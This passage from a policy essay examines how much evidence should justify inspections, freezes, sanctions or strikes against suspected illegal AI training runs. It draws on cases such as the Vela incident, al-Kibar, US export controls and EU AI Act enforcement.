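The panel's doubts came partly from a mismatch between the satellite's two light sensors during the second flash. It thought a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into both sensors. If so, the second sensor's reading would add little to the first's, because both sensors were on the same satellite and detecting light from the same debris. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, consider the meteoroid explanation much less likely than the panel did. They argue that most of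 the debris would have flown out of the sensors' view, and that a similar mismatch appeared in every confirmed explosion, though it began later in the flash.

Investigators also looked for evidence that did not depend on the satellite. Aircraft found no radioactive fallout, seismic records did not help, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. The lack of fallout is evidence against a test only to the extent that a small explosion over a remote ocean would have left enough to find. In 1980, the US Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound recordings and traced a signal to the area of the Prince Edward Islands. A senior defence intelligence official considered the signal characteristic of a nuclear explosion at sea and called the panel's report a political "whitewash".

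This was potentially the most valuable evidence, because a meteoroid striking a satellite would not make a noise in the ocean. But the laboratory's report was still classified when Burr and Cohen wrote in 2016, so outsiders could not judge how often natural sounds might produce a similar signal. Burr and Cohen favor the nuclear explanation. They report in *Revisiting 1979 VELA Mystery*, their account of a 2019 conference of former officials, that US agencies never reached a consensus.

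Even proof of an explosion would not have identified who caused it. President Carter wrote in his diary that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing." His administration had reasons to prefer "nothing", because confirming an Israeli test could have forced it to consider sanctions and endangered the new peace treaty between Israel and Egypt. Those reasons made the panel's conclusion harder for sceptics to trust, though they do not show that the panel was biased. A government that finds an ally's undeclared data centre could face the same problem.

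### Standards of evidence in law

Legal standards require more certainty as the consequences become more serious, though they rarely specify a percentage. Under US export rules, a "red flag" can be enough to oblige a seller to ask questions. Avellar's example is an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs. A seller may not avoid finding out by discouraging customers from discussing their plans.

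The US Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows officials to list an organisation if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Officials therefore do not have to prove a past breach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) uses the same standard.

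The rules do not define "reasonable cause" as a probability. In the 1,000-site example, a positive screening alone would be a weak basis for listing a site's owner, because about 50 innocent sites would also screen positive. An informant's report with details specific to one site would be a much stronger basis, even at a probability of 26.5 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the list can also cover addresses with a high risk of diversion. A company that uses such an address may then need a licence even if officials have no evidence about the company itself.

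Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) describes as near-certainty. In a smuggling case, they generally have to prove who acted and that the person did so knowingly, and a satellite image or an unresponsive chip cannot show either. False paperwork is better evidence of both. In the network that Arnold & Porter describe, the smugglers allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and declared them as generic computer parts. One man and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling at least $160 million of chips.

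The US prosecution of Huawei, which did not concern AI chips, shows how much longer a criminal case can take than a trade restriction. Prosecutors announced charges in early 2019, and a jury reached a verdict in November 2026, after an 11-week trial with more than 60 witnesses. The National's *Huawei found guilty of money laundering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that trade measures had largely excluded Huawei from the American market for most of that time.

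The jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts but acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Prosecutors had used the racketeering charge to present separate episodes as one criminal enterprise, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). The company plans to appeal.

International courts can be just as demanding when one state accuses another of a very serious offence. Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that charges of "exceptional gravity" require "fully conclusive" evidence, both that the acts happened and that the accused state was responsible. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, the court required "a high level of certainty". It found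 that Serbia had not itself committed genocide but had failed to prevent it at Srebrenica.

Bosnia also argued that a pattern of atrocities across many communities proved an intent to destroy the group. The court replied that a pattern would suffice only if it could point to nothing but that intent. In terms of likelihood ratios, this comes close to requiring evidence with no innocent explanation. No technical method for monitoring compute can provide such evidence alone. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) notes that the court allowed little flexibility even though evidence of intent is difficult to obtain.

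The accused state may also hold the missing evidence. Serbia refused to produce the full text of certain documents, and the court declined to order it to, though it acknowledged Bosnia's suggestion that the court might draw its own conclusions. No international court has ruled on a compute limit, so it is unclear whether an accusation of a secret training run would count as a charge of exceptional gravity. States could avoid some of this uncertainty by writing the standards of proof into a treaty, with a lower standard for ordering an inspection than for declaring a violation.

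## Whether to act on an uncertain detection

Suppose the authority in the 1,000-site example can close a site and seize its chips, or leave it alone. To choose, it needs the probability that the site contains a hidden cluster and some idea of how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability of a breach. H is the harm that closing the site would prevent if the breach is real, and F is the harm it would cause if the owner is innocent. Closing the site has an expected benefit of p × H and an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. It is therefore better than doing nothing when

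p × H > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + H)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms, so the authority does not have to express either in dollars. If H is three times F, the threshold is 25 per cent. The authority should then leave a site alone at 3.5 per cent, the probability after screening, and close it at 26.5 per cent, the probability after both screening and an informant's report. The decision to close is narrow, because if F is one unit of harm, closing the site prevents an expected 0.80 units and causes an expected 0.74.

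| H compared with F | Act when p is above | Positive results needed in the 1,000-site example |
|---|---|---|
| one-nineteenth | 95% | more than all three, which together give only 87% |
| equal | 50% | screening, informant and inspection |
| 3 times | 25% | screening and informant |
| 30 times | 3.2% | screening |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | none |

H is the harm that the action would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the breach threatens. If there is an even chance that the owner has already copied the model to another site, closing this one prevents only half as much harm on average. H then falls from 3F to 1.5F and the threshold rises to 40 per cent, so the authority should no longer close the site at a probability of 26.5 per cent.

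### The argument from catastrophic stakes

Some breaches might threaten so much harm that even a very small probability would seem to justify action. The argument has four premises:

1. A hidden training run could lead to a catastrophe as large as human extinction.
2. Acting against the run would prevent the catastrophe.
3. Acting against an innocent party would do far less harm, and the accuser could repair or compensate for most of it.
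4. An authority should choose the option with the better expected outcome.

The authority should therefore act even when a breach is improbable. This inference is valid because F/(F + H) approaches zero as H grows.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) support the first premise in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They consider a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But they use this to argue for a treaty, and their draft does not allow members to use force on weak evidence.

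A 10 per cent risk from AI development as a whole is also very different from the risk of one illegal training run. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times, and neither caused a catastrophe. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. This is reasonable, but it means that most runs just above the limit are probably harmless.

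H should therefore be the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that this particular run would cause it. Suppose the catastrophe would be ten million times as bad as a false accusation. If one illegal run in 10,000 would cause it, H is 1,000 times F. If one in 1,000 would, the threshold for action is 0.01 per cent, and if one in a million would, the threshold is 9 per cent. There is little evidence for choosing between these numbers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contrast AI with aviation, where accident records and known kinds of failure allow precise estimates of risk. They think the ways advanced AI might fail may be fundamentally unpredictable.

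### Acting against every site

If H is 1,000 times F, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. Every site starts with a 0.2 per cent probability of being guilty, so the authority should close all of them before screening any. Closing them would prevent harm worth 2,000F at the two guilty sites and cause harm worth 998F at the innocent ones.

Screening would help somewhat. An unflagged site has only about a 0.02 per cent chance of containing a hidden cluster, so the authority could leave it open and close only the 52 flagged sites, about 50 of them innocent. But once H exceeds roughly 4,700 times F, the threshold for closure also falls below 0.02 per cent, and the authority should close the unflagged sites too. Screening would then be pointless, because no result could change the decision.

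A defender of the argument could accept this result for mild measures. The monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft covers every cluster above the 16-H100 threshold, without prior suspicion. This is defensible because monitoring places the same modest burden on all owners and leaves them free to use their chips for permitted work. Those reasons don't justify closing 998 innocent data centres, and few people who accept the four premises would recommend doing so. At least one premise must therefore be wrong or incomplete.

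The third premise is the weakest, because it treats each false accusation as a separate, repairable event. After a few mistakes, innocent operators have less reason to cooperate, and governments start to doubt later accusations, even true ones. Suppose every hundred false closures caused one major country to leave the agreement, a loss of 500F. The average loss per false closure would then be 6F instead of F. With H at 1,000F, the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, which would protect the unscreened sites from closure but not the flagged ones.

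The target may also retaliate, whether it is guilty or innocent. If the harm from retaliation is R in both cases, the threshold becomes (F + R)/(F + H). With H at 3F and R equal to F, the threshold doubles from 25 to 50 per cent. If R is as large as H, action is never worthwhile, even when the authority is certain. Retaliation matters most between nuclear-armed states, where R could be catastrophic. Anyone who argues for action because the stakes are catastrophic should consider the worst outcome of acting as well as the worst outcome of doing nothing.

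An accuser may also exaggerate what it knows, because a state gains commercially and militarily when its rival loses a data centre. If a state would accuse 80 per cent of guilty rivals and 40 per cent of innocent ones, its accusation only doubles the odds of guilt (a likelihood ratio of 2). Exaggerating is easier when the stakes are very high, because the accuser then needs to persuade others only that a breach is possible.

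The rule also compares action only with doing nothing, but an authority usually has other choices. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention fines and the seizure of illicit chips. Each response has its own F and H, and the authority may also be able to check further before it decides. Suppose it could stop sales of new chips to the site's owner. Compared with closing the site, this would do one-hundredth as much harm to an innocent owner and prevent one-fifth as much harm by a guilty one. If H for closure is 3F, stopping sales is better than doing nothing when the probability of guilt is above about 1.6 per cent, and better than closure when it is below about 29 per cent. For the site at 26.5 per cent, the authority should therefore stop sales, even though closure would also be better than doing nothing.

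### Waiting for conclusive proof

The opposite policy is to take no coercive step until the evidence is conclusive. A false accusation against a powerful state could start a conflict, and nobody can undo an airstrike. An authority that waits can usually still act later, with better evidence. A fixed and demanding standard is also harder to manipulate than an estimate of H, which a government that wants to act can always raise.

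Under the rule, requiring 95 per cent certainty before acting implies that acting against an innocent party is 19 times as bad as letting a real breach continue. At 99 per cent, it is 99 times as bad. That may be right if the action is an attack on a nuclear-armed country over a modest training run, but it is much harder to believe if the innocent party would only lose a few servers temporarily.

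Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop dangerous AI systems before anyone finishes training them. After that, controls on training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control how the model is used. A finished model is also easy to copy, so an authority that seized the chips a week late might find that someone had already copied the weights elsewhere.

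A week is a realistic delay even under a strict timetable. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that another member suspects must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the agreement's governing council then calls for an inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. A state that used all of this time could delay inspection by about six days, plus the time the council took to decide. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run twice as large as the draft allows. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for the clarification alone.

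The suspect can use the delay to move chips, delete logs or agree on a story with its staff. The draft partly addresses this by letting officials watch the site during the final 24 hours and search people and vehicles that leave it. But a state learns it is suspected when it receives the first request for clarification, several days before that period begins.

A very high standard also weakens deterrence. In the 1,000-site example, an authority with a 95 per cent standard would never punish anyone, even after three positive results. An operator that knew this would have no reason to fear even a severe penalty.

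Acting on very weak evidence also weakens deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much more likely an operator is to be punished if it cheats than if it complies. If the authority closed every site, cheating would not raise that risk at all. If it closed every flagged site, a hidden cluster would face a 90 per cent chance of closure and an innocent site 5 per cent. If it also required an informant's report before closing a flagged site, those chances would fall to 72 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Most of the deterrence would remain, and the expected number of innocent sites closed would fall from 50 to four.

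### Triggers in MIRI's draft agreement

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft allows members to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may act on "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The target need not be a member. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members have no duty to enforce the ban against non-members, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

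The article requires these actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", members must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The article forbids members to use an action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The governing council reviews every action afterwards, and can call for sanctions if it finds that one was unnecessary or disproportionate.

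Members also agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, which is an attempt to reduce R in the rule. This might work for members that observe the agreement, but non-members have made no such promise, and a member under attack may well dispute that the requirements were met. A member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a possible target afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

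Article XII does not specify how probable a violation must be for the evidence to count as credible. The draft uses almost the same phrase, "credible information", for the evidence that justifies a challenge inspection, although an airstrike on an innocent party would do far more harm than an inspection. The proportionality requirement may be meant to ensure that a strike needs stronger evidence, but it leaves the acting state to decide how much stronger.

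The approval procedures are also backwards. An inspection needs the council's consensus, while a Protective Action needs no advance approval. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. A state that was refused an inspection could then treat the refusal as a reason to attack, and call the situation time-sensitive.

Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will let members wait for a ruling before they use force. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise gives the purpose of the dispute procedure as minimising unnecessary Protective Actions. But the text does not oblige members to wait. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security, and that by mentioning force openly they can at least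 attach conditions to it. This is a fair defence of having such an article, subject to the limits that international law places on countermeasures, but it does not explain why the agreement should require more consent for an inspection than for an attack.

### The Syrian reactor at al-Kibar

The trigger in Article XII requires evidence of both a prohibited activity and the aim of developing or deploying superintelligence. Intelligence agencies may be far more confident about one than the other, as they were with the building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria that Israeli aircraft destroyed on 6 September 2007.

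In April 2008, US intelligence officials said publicly that they had high confidence the building contained a nuclear reactor, which Syria had built with North Korean help. They had photographs from inside, and the design resembled North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. But they had only low confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities Syria would need, such as a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel.

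The officials said "low confidence" because they had little direct evidence, not because they thought a weapons programme unlikely. They believed that the reactor was for weapons, partly because it seemed unsuited to producing electricity or to research. A decision-maker who took "low confidence" as a low value of p would have misunderstood them.

The distinction influenced the American decision. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), President George W. Bush recalls telling Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. Bush preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it. Olmert thought this too risky, and Israel attacked alone.

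The two leaders could have agreed about the evidence and still reached different decisions. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel much more directly than the United States, so H was larger for Olmert. Bush had already invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and another mistake would have been especially damaging to him. Israel also had a reason to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it afterward could have spread radioactive material.

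Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. This finding supports the American assessment that the building was a reactor, but does not settle whether Syria intended to make weapons. Syria did not retaliate militarily, so R was small in this case, though neither government could have been sure of that beforehand.

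An undeclared data centre could present the same difficulty. Suppose an agency is 95 per cent sure that a building contains 50,000 AI chips and, if it does, 60 per cent sure that the owner is using them for a forbidden training run. The probability of the training run is then 57 per cent. An authority might reasonably penalise the owner for not declaring the building based on the 95 per cent probability that the chips are there, but it has to justify any harsher action that depends on the training run based on the 57 per cent probability.

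### Threats of mutual sabotage

Some strategists expect countries to attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one great power seemed close to developing superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, and fear of this would discourage everyone from trying. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure among the means they envisage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar series of escalating measures, including corrupting a rival's models and, near the extreme end, destroying chip supply chains.

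This scheme does not require anyone to have broken a rule. Here p is the probability that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, which is harder to estimate than the probability that a building contains too many chips. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a key assumption behind such threats is that rivals can monitor for some level of AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent what would follow.

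AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may misjudge a rival's progress in AI. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when China was preparing a national cloud service. The purchases would look much the same in either case, so their likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and they would be weak evidence for either explanation. American agencies might also miss an important advance in algorithms, because it would not show up in chip purchases. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors.

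Mistakes could also lead to more mistakes. If Washington thinks that Beijing may attack its data centres, waiting becomes riskier for Washington, which lowers the probability threshold at which it would strike first. Beijing can anticipate this and become more willing to strike too, which confirms Washington's fear. AI Frontiers calls this a "preemptive spiral". A very rapid breakthrough would make it worse, since neither government would have time to check an alarming report. Both would also have reasons to spread false information about their progress, and spying meant only to monitor a rival could look like an attempt to steal its technology.

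In reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they expect capable states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose measures to reduce the danger, including better communication and building data centres away from cities. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, governments will face the danger the critics identified anyway. That would be a reason to improve monitoring, but an attack on a misread signal would still be just as harmful.

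Two essays from RAND, a US research organisation, suggest ways to make such attacks less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and criticise the expectation that whoever develops human-level AI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

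Resilience lowers H, because a country that expects to survive a rival's success has less to gain from preventing it. If its estimate of H fell from 30 times F to three times F, the probability at which it should attack would rise from about 3 per cent to 25 per cent, leaving it much more room for error in judging what its rival was doing.

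## Staged verification compared with immediate action

In staged verification, an authority makes a series of checks, each more intrusive than the last, and withholds sanctions until a later check supports them. This gives it an alternative to both punishing a suspect immediately and doing nothing. Whether a check is worth making depends on how much it would reveal, how long it would take, what it would cost and what the suspect could do in the meantime.

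### Stages for a suspected cluster

The table sets out a sequence for a building that may hold an undeclared cluster. The times for the private query and the inspection come from Scher and colleagues' draft agreement and from existing arms-control procedures. The other times are rough assumptions.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Time | Main cost | What a guilty operator can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
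| Private query | An innocent explanation, if there is one | 2 to 10 days | Warns the suspect | Copy the model, agree on a story |
| Records | Chip purchases, electricity bills, customers | Days to weeks | Some business secrets | Forge or delete files |
| Remote measurement | Heat, power use, replies to pings | Hours to weeks | Equipment and analysts | Reduce the load, generate its own power |
| Inspection | How many chips are there and perhaps what they compute | 1 to 24 days' delay, then days on site | Exposure of confidential work | Remove servers, stage the scene |
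| Interim freeze | Little, but it preserves evidence | Immediate | Lost computing time | Use copies held elsewhere |
| Sanction | Nothing new | Months or years | Large if the operator is innocent | Appeal, retaliate |

The best order of steps depends on the case. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need the suspected country's permission, such as inspections, from those a government can use alone, such as satellite images, customs data and financial intelligence. An authority should generally finish with the methods it can use alone before it sends a private query, because a guilty operator who receives one may start hiding evidence. If the suspicion is weak and the likely explanation is a clerical mistake, it may be better to ask first and avoid unnecessary work for everyone. A freeze may also have to come before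 an inspection.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation for ambiguous findings. It starts with requests for clarification, which a permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle. Inspectors could then concentrate on the suspicious site, for example by sampling 3,000 of its chips for snapshots instead of the 60 they might sample elsewhere. If this did not resolve the question, the parties could let more people examine the operator's declarations and, eventually, its code. Such an investigation burdens the operator too, which gives honest operators a reason to keep good records.

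A dishonest operator might exploit the sequence by committing several small violations, none clear enough to reach the last stage. Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcers could respond to ambiguous findings by imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty some of the time. This would deter the strategy, but enforcers would also punish some operators whose guilt was uncertain.

### When it is better to check first

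Immediate action has an expected value of

p × H − (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability of a breach, H the harm that action would prevent and F the harm to an innocent party, as in the simple threshold for action. If the authority inspects first and acts only on a positive result, the expected value is

p × s × (H − D) − (1 − p) × f × F − k

Here s is the share of real breaches that the inspection detects, f is its false alarm rate, D is the part of H that the authority loses by waiting, and k is the cost of the inspection.

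Suppose F is 1 and H is 3. The inspection detects 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly reports a breach at 5 per cent of innocent sites, as in the 1,000-site example. Inspecting imposes a loss of 0.02, and the delay reduces the benefit of acting by 0.3. The authority should do nothing if p is below about 3 per cent, inspect if p is between 3 and 61 per cent, and act at once if p is higher.

Closing the site at 26.5 per cent without an inspection has an expected benefit of 0.06, compared with 0.59 for inspecting it first. Inspecting first is better because it would clear most innocent owners, and the delay would lose only a tenth of the benefit.

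The range depends heavily on D and s. A slow procedure can worsen both, because it gives a guilty operator time to finish the training run and remove evidence.

| Inspection | D | s | Do nothing below | Inspect first between | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.3 | 90% | 3% | 3% and 61% | 61% |
| Prompt, but the operator can hide evidence | 0.3 | 50% | 5% | 5% and 36% | 36% |
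| Slow | 2 | 90% | 7% | 7% and 30% | 30% |
| Slow, and the operator can hide evidence | 2 | 50% | 13% | 13% and 27% | 27% |

Even with the slow inspection and an operator who can hide evidence, checking first is still better over some range of probabilities. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, that range disappears only if waiting loses more than about 2.7 of the 3 units of benefit. Someone who argues for immediate action at a low probability therefore has to show that nearly all the benefit would be lost before the inspection finished, or that the inspection would hardly ever find anything.

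The case for several stages is even stronger when an authority has many weak suspicions. After screening, the authority in the example had 52 flagged sites, of which about two contained hidden clusters. Suppose it could first ask for records, at a cost of 0.002 per site, and that this step cleared 80 per cent of the innocent sites, wrongly cleared 10 per cent of the guilty ones, and raised D from 0.3 to 0.4.

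| Policy for the 52 flagged sites | Inspections | Hidden clusters closed | Innocent sites closed | Net benefit (F = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close all at once | 0 | 1.8 | 49.9 | −44.5 |
| Inspect all | 52 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Check records, then inspect the rest | 12 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The records check more than triples the net benefit, mostly because fewer innocent sites face an inspection that might go wrong. This assumes that errors in the records check and errors in inspections are independent. If innocent sites with confusing records also tended to confuse inspectors, the improvement would be smaller.

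These numbers are invented, and no one has measured s or f for inspections of AI clusters. The formula is more useful for finding where two sides disagree. A government that wants to act at once may believe that p is high, that D is large or that inspections do not work, and each belief requires different evidence.

### Interim freezes

An interim freeze is a temporary, reversible restriction that an authority imposes while it continues to check. It is meant to reduce D. If the suspected cluster is switched off, its operator can't use a week's delay to train on it.

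A freeze also harms innocent owners, so the formula must include a further loss, (1 − p) × c, where c is the harm to an innocent owner. Suppose a slow inspection would lose 2 units of benefit without a freeze but only 0.3 with one, and the freeze does 0.05 units of harm to an innocent owner. The range of probabilities in which the authority should inspect first then widens from 7–30 per cent to 5–60 per cent. For the site at 26.5 per cent, inspection is worth 0.55 with a freeze and 0.18 without one.

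The freeze would remain worthwhile for that site as long as it did an innocent owner less than about 0.55 units of harm, which is more than half the harm of closure. For a site at 3.5 per cent, the limit is a tenth of that, and even the low-harm freeze in the example would leave the authority worse off than leaving the site alone. A freeze therefore needs more evidence than an inspection, and an authority should not freeze every site that its screening flags.

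Baker and colleagues would reserve their version, a "precautionary pause" of some or all of a party's clusters, for extreme cases because of its economic cost. At the rental price they use elsewhere, $2 an hour per H100, switching off 10,000 H100s would cost about $480,000 a day, or about $2.9 million for a six-day freeze, which is 1.6 per cent of a year's rental income. The damage could be greater if the cluster served hospitals or other customers with no substitute.

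An authority could impose a milder freeze by stopping deliveries of new chips, ordering the operator to preserve its logs, or limiting the cluster's outside network connection so that nobody could copy a large model out of it. Limiting the connection would not stop a training run, but it might prevent the operator from moving the resulting model out of reach, provided that inspectors could supervise the connection and search people for storage drives as they left.

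A freeze does not work if the operator has already copied the model elsewhere. It is also difficult to enforce at a hidden site, where the authority may not know which chips are inside and may need the host government's consent to enter. A freeze also makes the remaining checks less urgent, so without a deadline it can become a permanent sanction that nobody has had to justify.

### Two American procedures

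The United States has a slow, staged procedure and a fast one for exported goods. The staged procedure applies when a foreign government prevents an end-use check. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a possible ground for adding a company to the Entity List.

An accompanying memorandum set two deadlines, which JD Supra summarises. If officials cannot carry out a check within 60 days of requesting it, BIS begins the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. If the host government prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period started on the day of the memorandum, 7 October 2022, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity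 Lists*.

The first listing, on the Unverified List, has fairly mild consequences. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) explains that exporters can no longer use licence exceptions for the company, and must obtain a statement from it before they ship goods that need no licence. A company may be listed even if it has done nothing wrong, because officials could not find it at its address or its government did not answer their request. BIS says that in such cases it may lack enough information to add the company to the Entity List, so the Unverified List lets it respond to missing evidence without treating the company as guilty.

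BIS used the procedure on 16 December 2022, 70 days after the memorandum. It moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because their government had prevented checks for at least 60 days. It also removed 27 companies and institutes, 26 of them Chinese, from the Unverified List after verifying that they were legitimate. Earlier that month, BIS head Alan Estevez said he had seen a "change in attitude" in China's commerce ministry (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China*, 2022).

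The deadlines probably helped in China, where companies still had American trade to lose. They helped less in Russia, which was already under severe export restrictions because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Bureau of Industry and Security has continued to use the Unverified List and added 18 more parties in April 2025, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025).

The deadlines are still long compared with a training run. In 120 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 40 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The procedure also ends with a restriction on future exports, which would not stop the company from using chips it already had.

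The fast procedure is a temporary denial order, which bars a person or company from trading in goods subject to US export rules. Under eCFR's *Temporary denials*, a senior Commerce official can issue the order without hearing the other side if BIS shows that it is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation. A violation can be imminent because it is about to happen or very likely. BIS can show that a violation is likely by pointing to past conduct, such as an earlier violation that was deliberate and covert rather than a technical mistake.

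The order lasts at most 180 days. The company can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary of Commerce then has five working days to make it. The order stays in force during the appeal. If BIS wants to renew the order, it must normally notify the company, which can then oppose the renewal and ask for a hearing. Unlike the 60-day procedure, this process imposes the restriction before the argument about evidence. eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* lists other quick steps, including suspending existing licences.

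The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can request any number of renewals of a temporary denial order, each for a full year if the apparent violations continue. In March 2008, the US Commerce Department issued a 180-day order against the Iranian airline Mahan Airways, and BIS was still renewing it in 2024, citing a pattern of repeated violations. The renewals may have been justified, but an order that lasts more than 16 years is not temporary in practice. An interim freeze on a data centre would be safer with a fixed maximum length, after which the authority would have to prove its case or let the owner resume work.

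### Megaspeed's 17 months

The investigation of Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows how slow the stages can be when no deadline applies. Commerce carried out its on-site check with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce added the company to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026.

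The listing came during a public controversy over Megaspeed's links to Nvidia. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, Eastland and Diaz quote the official reason, a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies would be or become involved in diversion. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Because the listing is based on a risk, outsiders cannot tell from it whether the investigators had found proof of past diversion or learned anything important since June 2025.

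If the suspicions are correct, the delay may have allowed more chips to reach China. Nvidia reduced that risk when it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which acted much like an interim freeze on direct sales. But Nvidia's ban did not bind other suppliers or stop Megaspeed from moving chips it already had. BIS could have sought a temporary denial order at that point, though it is unclear whether its evidence would have met the test for an imminent violation.

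Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision on blacklisting within 30 days. Such a deadline would stop officials from putting off the decision, but it could also push them to list a company on weak evidence unless they could impose a temporary restriction while they continued to investigate.

### Enforcement steps in the European Union

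The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Before that, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, relied on cooperation with developers. It can still begin with a structured dialogue, in which a developer can explain how it complies or offer to change its practices. The next step is a formal request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

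If the answers are insufficient, the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model and demand access to it through its programming interface or source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk. "In extreme cases", a spokesman said in September 2026, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the fines among the powers that began in August.

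The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set concerned safety, security and external testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

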